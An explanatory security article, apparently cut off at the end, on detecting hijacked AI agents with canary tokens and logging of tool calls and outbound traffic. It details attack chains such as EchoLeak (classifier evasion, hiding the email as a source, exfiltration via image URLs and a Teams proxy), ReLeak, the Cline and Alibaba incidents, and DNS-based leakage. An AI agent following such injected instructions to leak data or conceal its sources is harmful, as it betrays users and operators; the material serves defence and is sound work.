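# Canary tokens and exfiltration telemetry for detecting silent compromise of AI agents

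## How an agent can leak data without anyone noticing

A canary token is planted data with no legitimate use, such as a fake customer record or a password that nobody needs, so any appearance or use of it is a sign that data has leaked. Security teams have set such decoys for human intruders since at least the early 2000s, under the older name honeytokens. The same decoys can expose theft through AI agents, which can pass private data to a stranger without their users or operators knowing. They work best alongside exfiltration telemetry. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, and telemetry is the record a system makes of its own activity. For an agent, that record mainly covers its outbound requests and the tools it uses.

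An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or web requests, to carry out a task. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For example, a call to a function that sends email would include a recipient and a message body. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input at a given moment. The context also holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and any documents brought in for the task.

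The problem arises because all of this reaches the model as one run of text. The software developer Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a line asking for the user's private data to be sent to a certain address. The model may well send it. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no account on the system, since sending an email to an inbox the agent reads can be enough.

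Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider could have written, and can communicate outward. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The outward channel is the easiest to overlook because it need not look like sending anything. A tool that loads an image from the web makes a request to someone's server, and the address in that request can carry stolen text. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub met all three conditions by itself. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that exposed what it had read.

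Many useful agents meet the conditions by design. A mail assistant, for example, needs to read strangers' emails, consult private files and send replies.

### EchoLeak, step by step

A silent compromise is a successful injection that neither the user nor the operator notices while it happens. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, built the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and public disclosure followed on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline and the attack chain from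 public material, without reproducing the attack.

The attack begins with an email to an employee. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to spot injected instructions. The researchers got past it by wording the email as though it addressed the employee, without mentioning AI or Copilot.

Copilot retrieves the email only when it seems relevant to a question the employee asks. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many everyday office topics, so that some part would resemble whatever the employee asked about. Copilot then placed the email in its context alongside the company's internal documents.

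The hidden instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive item in that context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation steers the model towards data the text's sender has no right to see. Another instruction, disguised as a compliance rule, stopped Copilot from citing the email as a source.

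Copilot had a filter that removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. A link would still have required a click, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image, which a browser loads automatically.

The last barrier was the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted the Teams service, which then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the secret. The attacker could read the secret in the server's log.

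Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral list the logs each party held, so the table's entries for what the employee, the employer and Microsoft could have seen are inferences from where each step ran.

| Step | Employee | Employer | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | One more email | A plain text message in the mail log | A classifier result of "harmless" |
| Copilot retrieves it | Only the question the employee typed | Little, since retrieval ran on Microsoft's servers | The email and internal documents in one context |
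| Copilot writes its answer | An answer that does not cite the email | The same answer, if the employer keeps transcripts | The full answer, with the secret inside an image address |
| The browser loads the image | At most a broken image | A request to an approved Teams domain | A Teams request with an outside address as its argument |
| Teams fetches the address | Nothing | Nothing | An outbound request to an unfamiliar server |

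The employer's best chance of noticing the leak was the browser's request to Teams, but a log of domain names alone would have shown only routine Microsoft traffic. Microsoft had all the evidence, but it was scattered across several services. Ravia adds that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. An employer can have even less evidence when the request comes from the vendor's servers, as it did in *ShadowLeak*, a 2025 demonstration against OpenAI's Deep Research agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company's own records could miss that request entirely.

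Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done, largely unnoticed, in a widely used product.

### Why prevention is not enough

Copilot remained vulnerable after the EchoLeak fix. On December 3, 2026, the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three new ways to steal data from Copilot with an email, under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes them. Microsoft's classifier again failed to stop the emails. In one attack, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image address that contained the secret. In another, Copilot generated a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems opened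 it. The third sent data out through the supposedly isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained this pattern in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The article compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no enforced division between the two, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Gavish (2026) of Google takes much the same view in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*,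 writing that it is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from. Tests support this view. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat every published defence they tried once they adapted their attacks to it.

There is a serious case for not building such agents at all. Willison advises users who combine tools to avoid the trifecta, and he distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. David C says a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A milder rule, which the NCSC article takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outsider who sends an email has no right to internal files. It would also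 stop a customer service agent from looking up the account of the customer whose email it is reading, unless the developers find a safe way to allow that one lookup.

Companies that keep all three conditions because their work depends on them accept some risk of theft. Detection cannot bring stolen data back, but an operator who learns of a leak the same day can limit the damage by cancelling the exposed passwords and closing the route before the next email arrives. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early.

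### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft many times. In June 2025, Willison listed three cases from the preceding weeks, including EchoLeak, and fourteen from between April 2023 and February 2025 in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that carried data out. These cases show that the method works on real products, but there is much less evidence about how often criminals use it.

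The broadest count of attempts comes from a study of the public web that Google researchers published in April 2026. They searched Common Crawl, an archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for familiar injection phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection itself. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants favour one business over its rivals, and text meant to keep agents off a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and these were crude. The example Google published was a site owner's experiment.

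Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying count, so the increase may be from a very low base.

The true number of attempts could be higher. The archive leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a web crawl does not cover email, the route that EchoLeak took. Searching for stock phrases also favours clumsy attacks. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI, so the search would probably have missed it even if someone had posted it on a web page. An instruction on a page is only an attempt, though, and the study did not measure whether any agent obeyed one.

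Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes Google's findings alongside those that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week. Forcepoint found pages aimed at agents that can make payments, including one with a complete PayPal transaction written out for the agent to execute. Some of the same wording appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

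At least one real theft may have begun with an injection. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a tampered version of Cline CLI, an AI coding assistant. The release installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without their consent, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) links the incident to a discovery by the security researcher Adnan Khan. Cline had an agent that read every new bug report automatically and had far more permissions than it needed. Khan found that an attacker could steal the project's credentials by hiding instructions in a report's title. The thief could plausibly have obtained the credential this way, but The Hacker News did not establish that. The damage was small because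 OpenClaw is not malicious software.

In a case from December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its official command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to hand over details from the user's computer, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The details included the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a countermeasure against automated abuse and said it would stop sending them in this form. A developer noticed them because his ordinary queries began to fail. He supplied none of the details, and there is no evidence that any agent did. His checks indicated that the messages came from Alibaba's own servers, so "untrusted content" has to include replies from a supplier that a company pays and otherwise trusts.

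The small number of known losses is only weak evidence that losses are rare, because poor detection would also keep that number low. When a compromise is silent, the user doesn't complain and the operator doesn't file an incident report, so it becomes public only if somebody discovers it later.

### From honeytokens to hosted canary tokens

Decoys offer a way round this difficulty because they do not require anyone to recognise an attack. The word "honeytoken" dates from February 21, 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros used it in an email to an intrusion detection mailing list. Lance Spitzner had just argued in the same thread that the main advantage of honeypots, decoy computers with no real work to do, was that they raised few alerts. Conventional sensors in a large organisation might raise 5,000 alerts a day, while a honeypot might raise five or ten, most of them worth acting on. Paes de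 Barros asked why the decoy had to be a machine when it could be an account or a document. Spitzner forwarded the email to a second list the same day, in *HoneyTokens* (2003).

Spitzner developed the idea that July in a paper on Symantec's website (2003). His main example is a hospital database with a fake patient called John F. Kennedy. No doctor has a reason to open the record, so an employee who does is probably prying. Spitzner acknowledged that the practice was older than the word. Map makers had long drawn in false towns to catch copyists, and the astronomer Cliff Stoll planted files to track a hacker in the 1980s. Spitzner thought honeytokens would be most useful against insiders, whose activity looks normal because their access is legitimate. An agent following an attacker's instructions is in a similar position because it uses valid permissions and approved tools. He also warned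 that an employee may touch a decoy out of confusion, without meaning any harm.

The early versions needed someone to write the decoy and configure a sensor to watch for it. Thinkst, a security company, removed most of that work with a free service it presented at the Black Hat conference (*BlackHat 2015*, 2015). A companion post, Thinkst's *Canarytokens.org*, explains the principle using the web bug, an invisible image with a unique address. When someone opens an email that contains the image, their software requests the address, and the sender learns that the email has been read. Thinkst extended this to other events, such as someone reading a file or querying a database. EchoLeak relied on the same automatic image request, but the address carried stolen data to the attacker. Thinkst's service is still free and needs no account, and *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* now lists the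 configuration entries for agents' tools among the places to put a token.

### An invented company

Volume affects where a company should put such decoys and what it should record, so this example uses fixed figures. An invented company has an agent that reads incoming mail, checks suppliers' invoices against internal records and sends replies. The agent handles 20,000 sessions a day, each a single task from start to finish, which comes to 5 million a year over 250 working days. It also sends emails, requests web pages and takes other outward actions 5,000 times a day, or 1.25 million times a year.

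All three of Willison's conditions hold. Anyone who knows its email address can write to the agent, the records include customers' details and bank accounts, and sending mail is part of its job.

If one session a year is a real compromise, staff who read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions a day would get through 250,000 in a year and have a 5% chance of opening the compromised one. Even if they opened it, they might miss the compromise if the session contained only a sensible answer and a broken image. The rate of one a year is an illustrative guess, because neither Google's study nor the published incidents give a way to estimate the rate for a single company.

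## Choosing and planting canary tokens

An operator can plant canary tokens in any text its agent can reach, including supplier records, settings files and the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt). Some tokens are inert strings, which the operator has to find by searching the agent's outgoing text. Others trigger an alert to the operator when an outsider uses them, for example by trying to log in with a fake password.

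Scanning outgoing text can stop a theft before any data leaves, but only where the operator can read the traffic. In EchoLeak, the secret travelled through Microsoft's services, where the employer had no scanner. A fake password in the employee's mail could have raised an alarm whatever the route, but only if Copilot had picked it and the attacker had then tried it. By then the attacker would have had the data. A company can combine the two methods by adding its fake passwords to the strings it scans for.

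| Kind of token | What fires it | Who receives the alarm | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string in the system prompt | The string appears in outgoing text | The operator, from its own scanner | None if the scan runs before sending | Leaks that omit or encode the string |
| Decoy credential | Someone tries to use it | The token's owner, through the service that monitors it | 2 to 30 minutes after use for an Amazon key | Thieves who never try it |
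| Unique web address or DNS name | Software requests the address or looks up the name | The token's owner, through the service that hosts it | Short, once someone follows it | Thieves who read the text offline or ignore the address |
| Decoy record or file | A log shows that someone opened it, or a scanner finds its contents in outgoing text | The operator | None for a scan, longer for a log | Thefts of other records |
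| Decoy tool | The agent calls it | The operator, from the software that runs the agent | None | Thefts that use ordinary tools |

### Marker strings

In 2023 an open-source project called Rebuff brought the idea to language models. In *Rebuff*, Pienaar and Anver define a canary word as a unique word or phrase that the operator adds to the prompt and that should never appear in the output. The software put a random string at the start of the prompt and searched the model's answer for it. A match suggested that someone had induced the model to recite its instructions. Rebuff then stored a numerical representation of the input to help it recognise similar ones. The developers called it a prototype, and the project closed in May 2025.

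The model can easily recite its instructions without the canary word. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, found that the default canary words in Rebuff and a similar tool, Vigil, caught almost none of 11,000 successful prompt thefts. They suspect that the model did not treat the word as part of its instructions, partly because Vigil surrounded it with punctuation that looked like a code comment. Detection in Rebuff rose sharply when they added a line to the prompt telling the model that the word was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions.

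Even a reliable marker only protects the system prompt. An attack like EchoLeak takes one valuable item from the context and leaves the marker behind, so the company also needs canary strings in the data a thief would want. An exact search will still miss a string if the agent encodes it or splits it across several messages.

The scanner also has to check tool-call arguments. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built a research prototype that scans the model's written answers, and they call credentials sent in tool-call arguments a severe blind spot. The invented company's agent sends email through a tool call, so its scanner has to read the subject and body of each message before the email function runs.

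### Decoy credentials

A common decoy credential is a pair of access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. According to Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, any use of the keys through AWS's programming interface triggers an alert. The alert arrives 2 to 30 minutes later because it first passes through Amazon's logs.

In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) describe how their system, SPACECRAB, detects the use of planted AWS keys. Each key has a policy that denies every action on every resource, so a thief who tries it gets an error, and AWS logs the failed attempt. A small program searches the log for keys listed in SPACECRAB's database. When it finds one, it sends an alert with the key's stored details, such as where the key was and who is responsible for it.

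However, Amazon's logs do not record every request. *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, a guide from Tracebit, which sells decoys, gives the example of reading a stored file, which Amazon logs only if the customer has turned on a particular setting. *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a second check that Thinkst added. Amazon separately records when someone last used each key, and if that time is later than anything in the log, Thinkst sends the alert anyway. Tracebit notes that this record exists only for long-lived keys. It also recommends explicitly denying the key every action, since a key with no permissions of its own might still gain access through a policy attached to another resource.

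Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, caught an intruder with such a key in 2025. On April 26 a faulty automated workflow on GitHub exposed some of the company's credentials. The attacker copied secrets from its code repositories and ran TruffleHog, a program that finds credentials and tests whether they work. Some of the copied keys were decoys, so the test set off an alert that led staff to the entry point. The attacker had tried to hide by deleting traces of the intrusion from GitHub. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) calls the decoys the primary signal that someone was inside and says staff contained the intrusion within minutes. The attack did not involve an AI agent, but a key leaked through one would set off an alert in the same way.

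A decoy credential triggers an alert only when someone tries to use it. An attacker who wants customers' bank details may ignore credentials, and one who steals the decoy may wait weeks before using it.

### Web addresses and DNS names

DNS translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Thinkst's *DNS Canarytoken* explains how to get a unique name that triggers an alert whenever anyone looks it up. A company can put the name in a settings file as the address of a fake database. Software has to look up the name before it can connect, so it can trigger the alert even if a firewall then blocks the connection. The name can also carry about 125 bytes of extra data. A program that inserts the token into a document could use this space for a session number, so that the alert would identify the session in which the document leaked.

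A web address token works similarly, but fires when a person or program requests the page. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* calls these the noisiest tokens, because people click on links, and programs that build software or index documents fetch any address they find. The company's own agent might also open the address during a harmless task.

A thief can easily avoid setting off either token. The EchoLeak attacker could read the stolen text in a server log without opening any address it contained. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) note that tokens of this type fail when the thief works offline or behind an anonymising service, and when software strips active content from a file. Their alternative is to hide an identifier in the text's spacing, characters or choice of words. A scanner can then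 recognise a copied passage, but only if it sits somewhere along the text's route.

### Decoy records and files

A decoy record can be a fake customer, supplier or invoice. The operator can watch for someone opening it or for its contents appearing in outgoing text. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a tool that automates the first method in AWS. The tool creates fake database tables, file stores and stored secrets, then configures Amazon's logging so that activity involving them triggers an email.

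Opening a decoy is weaker evidence against an agent than against a person. No doctor had a reason to open Spitzner's fake patient record, but an agent's search tool may return several records that resemble the one it needs. Suppose the invented company has a fake supplier whose name resembles a real one, and the search returns it in one of every 10,000 harmless sessions. With 20,000 sessions a day, an alarm on every read would sound falsely about twice each working day. An alarm on outgoing text would sound only if the agent passed the record on.

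A fake supplier used as a canary token should have a detail that exists nowhere else, such as a validly formatted bank account number that no bank has issued. The scanner can search for this number, which an agent is less likely to reword than a name or address. The finance department also has to block payments to the fake supplier, in case someone sends an invoice in its name.

### Decoy tools

An operator can add tools that no task needs to the list of tools an agent may call. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector based on such tools in prompt-shield, an open-source library that looks for prompt injection. The detector has five default tool names: `priv_esc_helper`, `system_key_dump`, `admin_shell`, `sudo_execute_raw` and `internal_debug_console`. The operator can register these as tools that do nothing, or choose other names.

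The detector reports an attack with a confidence of 1.0 if the agent calls one of the tools, and 0.95 if one of the names merely appears in incoming text. Munirathinam says a call is proof of an injection, with 100% precision, because no harmless request leads to these names. This assumes that agents never call a decoy by mistake, but a confused model might, much as Spitzner's employee might open a decoy record by mistake. The detector passed 20 software tests, which show that it recognises a call when one occurs, but Munirathinam has not yet included it in the library's comparative evaluation. A name in incoming text is weaker evidence of an attack than a call, since an email that discusses prompt-shield would set off the alarm.

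The default names appeal to an attacker who wants more power over the system. An attacker who only wants data doesn't need tools with such names. In the invented company, the ordinary tools for looking up a supplier and sending an email are enough. A decoy called `export_all_supplier_accounts` might catch more of these thefts, but a model might also choose it for a legitimate request, which would make the alarm less reliable.

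Decoy tools can also be placed outside the agent's tool list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools on other servers. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there* (2026) describes a decoy MCP server whose tools appear to provide credentials. A company that already uses MCP would add the server to its settings file but leave it disabled, and set an alert for calls to its tools. A company that does not use MCP can set an alert for any connection to the server, which would show that an agent has read the settings file. These alerts mainly expose an outsider's agent, or an intruder who has read the file.

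*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) also deals with outsiders' agents, describing decoys and traps that detect or disrupt AI systems attacking a network. An operator uses prompt-shield to watch its own agent for signs that someone else is directing the agent.

### Placement and the registry

A token must be somewhere an attacker would look but people doing ordinary work would not. Tracebit warns against placing a few keys by hand with no plan for replacing them, and against putting them where nobody or everybody will find them. Its example is the standard AWS credentials file on a laptop. Some malware searches that file, so a decoy key there is useful, but an engineer may use it by accident if it is the default entry. The same key would rarely cause a false alarm on a chief executive's laptop.

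For an agent, the relevant places are those its tools can reach. A decoy key on an engineer's laptop does not help the invented company if the agent can only read mail and supplier records. The best position is beside real data of the same kind, so that an agent instructed to collect all the suppliers' bank details also collects the fake ones.

Each location needs its own token. If the same key sits in ten places, an alert shows that something has leaked but not where. For its code on GitHub, Grafana Labs used one key available across the whole organisation to reveal any breach, and a separate key for each repository to locate it.

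The company also needs a registry that links every token to its location. SPACECRAB's entries included the location and an owner, whom Bourke and Grzelak describe as the person whose problem it is if someone uses the key. The need sounds obvious, but Thinkst warns customers about receiving an alert that reads only "test" and having no idea where they planted the token. The invented company's registry might begin like this:

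| Token | Location | Alarm | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Agent's system prompt | Scanner finds it in outgoing text | Agent team |
| AWS key pair | Old settings file that the agent can read | Someone tries the key | Infrastructure team |
| Fake supplier's bank account number | Supplier database | Scanner finds it in outgoing text | Finance team |
| DNS name of a fake database | Internal technical guide | Someone looks up the name | Infrastructure team |
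| Decoy tool | Agent's tool list | Agent calls it | Agent team |

The agent must not have access to the registry of decoys, because injected instructions could otherwise make it check the registry and avoid every decoy. Tracebit advises against putting sensitive details in the name attached to an AWS key, since anyone who holds the key can read that name.

A registry can also fail without anyone noticing. The *Canary tokens* documentation for grith, a program that scores the actions an agent attempts and denies the risky ones, describes an example in version 0.3.1. The command that adds a token prints a confirmation, but it changes only a temporary copy that disappears when the command ends, so listing the tokens immediately afterwards shows none. A token added through grith's programming interface reaches the running program but is lost at the next restart. The only lasting method is to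 write the token into a configuration file and restart the program.

Even if a token survives the restart, grith checks for it in only some places. The program automatically denies a call if it finds a registered token in an outgoing web address, a network address, a command or the name of a file that the agent writes. It does not check file reads or message bodies, so it would miss a fake account number in the text of an email, which is the invented company's most likely route for theft. It also does not send a separate alert for a canary token or replace tokens automatically.

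Grafana Labs recommends triggering a few tokens after planting them to check that the alerts arrive. The grith example suggests repeating the test after every restart and through every outward channel the agent has.

### Replacing tokens and avoiding accidents

Once a token fires, the thief may know it is a decoy, or may sell it. Grafana Labs archives the old token for the investigation and plants a new one with a different, ordinary-looking name, such as `AWS_API_CREDS` rather than `CANARY_TOKEN_AWS`.

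Tokens that never fire also need replacing, because the older a token is, the less precisely an alarm dates the theft. If a two-year-old key fires, the theft could have happened at any time in those two years. Tracebit explains that AWS also issues temporary keys that last up to 36 hours. An alarm from one of these places the theft within that period, but a thief who waits two days before trying the key escapes detection.

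A middle option is to plant a new long-lived key every month and keep the old ones active and monitored. An alarm then shows roughly when the key was stolen, however long the thief waited to use it. An AWS account can hold up to 10,000 long-lived keys, so it can cover 833 locations with 12 months of keys for each.

Accidental alarms come mainly from people and programs with good reasons to look around. Several Grafana employees set off tokens while exploring, before the company had announced that the tokens existed. An announcement reduces such mistakes but may also warn a dishonest employee. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that tokens exist and whom to call if they touch one, but to share the locations only with the people who investigate alarms.

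Secret scanners, which search a company's code for exposed passwords, can set off false alarms because some test whatever they find, including canary tokens. Grafana Labs limits its use of tokens in public repositories for this reason. Inside the company, security staff can exclude the tokens from the scanner's tests, but the exclusion list then needs the same protection as the registry.

Backup software reads every record, so an alarm that triggers when a token is read has to exempt the backup software's account. Backups also contain copies of the tokens. If a thief steals a backup and tries a key from it, the registry will point to the key's original location, so each registry entry should also list the backups that contain the token.

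A company's other agents can trip the decoys too. Tracebit's *How do I verify an AI agent hasn't been hijacked* says that approved coding agents will touch a decoy eventually. Tracebit's product steers them away and labels each AI-related alert by whether the agent was approved. Operators should be careful about steering agents through the prompt, because if the prompt lists the records to avoid, an attacker can refer to that list in their own instructions.

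### Making decoys believable

An attacker who recognises a decoy can avoid it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% of the time without that description. A whole honeypot has more recognisable features than a single key, but standard decoy keys have some too. TruffleHog identifies Thinkst's free AWS keys without testing them, according to Grafana Labs, which used the paid version. Companies can avoid some of these signs by running the token service themselves. Thinkst also lets customers put web and DNS tokens under their own domain name.

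A convincing decoy needs to fit its surroundings as well as have the right format. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) compared 32 fake credentials written to suit particular organisations with 32 made from generic templates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets scored almost the same for correct format (0.88 and 0.84) but differed much more in how well they fitted the organisation (0.71 and 0.40). That larger gap was largely built in, because the scoring rules reward names belonging to the organisation and the generator inserts those names. The reported 100% "human acceptance" also comes from a formula, and no people judged the credentials. Still, Tracebit gives similar advice from practice, noting that a permanent key stands out on a laptop where all the others are temporary.

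Chauhan and Revankar generate fake credentials from the character patterns of real ones. For each type of credential, they count how often one character follows another in a collection of real examples. They add random noise to these counts, then use the noisy counts to generate new strings. If "7" often follows "Q" in the real keys, it will tend to do so in the fakes.

The noise protects the real keys, since the operator expects thieves to see the fakes. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the noise. Adding or removing any one real credential can change the probability of getting a particular table of noisy counts by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 2.7 for ε = 1. Studying the table, or any number of fakes made from it, therefore reveals only a limited amount about any single real key.

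This protection makes the canary tokens less realistic. A 20-character key contains 19 pairs of neighbouring characters, so removing it changes the counts by 19 in total. The standard method therefore adds noise with an average size of 19/ε to every count. At ε = 0.1 the average is 190, which would hide the patterns in a small collection of keys.

The guarantee does not cover whether a thief can tell the fakes from real keys, which Chauhan and Revankar check separately using statistical tests and a small neural network trained to distinguish them. A model of neighbouring characters cannot reproduce a rule that covers the whole string, such as a check digit calculated from all the others, and it does not account for the file where the key will appear.

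### How many decoys to plant

Suppose the agent's context contains m real credentials and k decoys that look equally plausible, and an attacker gets the agent to send out one of them at random. The chance that it is a decoy is k/(m + k). The scanner misses a leaked decoy with probability β, so it catches one with probability 1 − β. Chauhan and Revankar multiply the two:

P(caught) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

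With four real keys, four decoys and a miss rate of 0.01, the detection probability is 4/8 × 0.99 = 0.495. With 12 decoys, it rises to 12/16 × 0.99, or about 0.74. Reaching 0.90 takes 40 decoys, and the probability cannot exceed 0.99 however many are added.

Only one string leaks, so the scanner has one chance to catch it. The formula 1 − β^k would be wrong here because it treats each decoy as another chance. Detection becomes more likely when more keys are stolen. If the agent sends two of the eight keys at random, the chance that at least one is a decoy rises from 50% to 79%. Decoys work best against intruders who copy and test secrets in bulk, as the one at Grafana Labs did.

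Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption, not a security theorem. It depends heavily on the key being chosen at random. If a line in the context says that the third key opens the supplier database, an attacker can ask for the key to that database, and the agent will send the real one. The chance of picking a decoy then falls from k/(m + k) to almost zero, however many decoys there are.

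Chauhan and Revankar treat a clue to which key is real as a setup error by the operator. But an agent that has to take its key from context needs something there to show which key to use. Decoys placed beside real keys are therefore least reliable in these systems, where the real keys are also most exposed.

The better solution, which their prototype uses, is to keep real credentials out of the context. The software that runs the tools holds them in a separate table. When the model writes a call to look up a supplier, the software attaches the right key without showing it to the model. The context then contains only decoys, so m is 0 and the formula gives 0.99 with a single decoy. More importantly, the agent has no real key to reveal. An attacker can still get the agent to use a key by asking it to look up a supplier's bank account and email the answer.

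The agent has to read supplier records to check an invoice, so they cannot stay out of the context in the same way. Suppose the invented company has 2,000 real suppliers and adds 20 fake ones. An attacker who obtains one record at random has about a 1% chance of getting a fake. With 200 random records, the chance of getting at least one fake rises to about 88%, before allowing for anything the scanner misses. An attacker who asks only for the bank account of one named supplier will not touch a fake record.

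## Recording outbound requests and tool calls

An attacker who avoids every decoy still has to get the data out. Records of the agent's tool calls and egress (traffic leaving systems the company controls) can show what the agent sent, where it sent it and what it had read beforehand. No single log covers every route, because different machines send the data on different routes.

### Ways data can leave

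A link or image in the agent's answer can leak data through the program that displays it, as in EchoLeak. A link may leak data without a click, because some chat programs automatically fetch a preview of it. The request comes from the user's browser or the chat service after the agent has finished its work.

Web fetches, messages and uploads go through the agent's own tools. A fetch can carry data in the address, as an image request can. An email or chat message can carry it in the body, subject line or an attachment. An upload can go to the attacker's account on a service the company already uses, such as GitHub or a file store. A log of domain names would show nothing unusual in that case, so the record should also include the destination account or folder.

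Code execution is harder to track. If an agent can write and run a program, the program can open its own connections. The tool call contains only the program's text, which might not show the destination, because the program could work it out while running or download a package that makes the connection.

A DNS lookup can carry data out even if a firewall blocks every connection that follows. The attacker registers a domain and runs the server that answers lookups for it. A program inside the company's network looks up a name under that domain, with the stolen text encoded in the first part of the name. The company's DNS resolver, the server that handles lookups for its machines, passes the whole name to the attacker's server. Thinkst's DNS tokens can carry about 125 bytes per lookup. At that rate, a bank account number fits in one lookup and a 10 KB document takes 80.

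### Where to record

A company can record an agent's outbound requests and tool calls in six places. Two are specific to AI: the model gateway, a server that passes requests between the company's applications and its model suppliers, and the tool dispatcher, the software that runs the functions the model calls.

| Recording point | What it sees | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Prompts, answers and the tool calls the model asks for | Whether a call ran, and anything that bypasses the gateway |
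| Tool dispatcher | Each function that ran, with its arguments, result and session | Connections made by code the agent runs, and images that load later |
| Network proxy | The domain, time and size of each web request, and the full address if it decrypts traffic | Which document prompted the request, and any traffic from a vendor's servers |
| DNS resolver | Every name the company's machines ask it to look up | What they send afterwards, and lookups through an outside resolver |
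| Client that displays the answer | Links and images in the answer, and which of them load | Anything the agent did before it answered |
| Vendor's audit log | Whatever the vendor chooses to include | Everything else |

The hypothetical company should start by recording calls at the dispatcher, because it handles every email the agent sends. The dispatcher can also record which session made each call, which a proxy normally cannot.

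A proxy is still useful as an independent check. If it records a request from the agent's server that matches no tool call, something has bypassed the tools, perhaps a program the agent wrote. Matching requests to tool calls by time alone can produce errors when many sessions run at once, so the dispatcher should pass an identifier to the proxy with each request. The proxy should also decrypt traffic, because one that recorded only domain names would have missed EchoLeak.

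Ordinary software should write these records, because a model's account of its own actions is only as reliable as the model, which may be following an attacker's instructions. The agent's machine should be able to add records to the store but not change or delete them, since intruders often try to remove their traces, as the one at Grafana Labs did.

### ShadowLeak and agents on a vendor's servers

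The customer's own recording points are of little use when the agent, its tools and its network connection all belong to the vendor. *ShadowLeak*, a 2025 report from the security company Radware, demonstrates this with ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users could connect the agent to their Gmail accounts.

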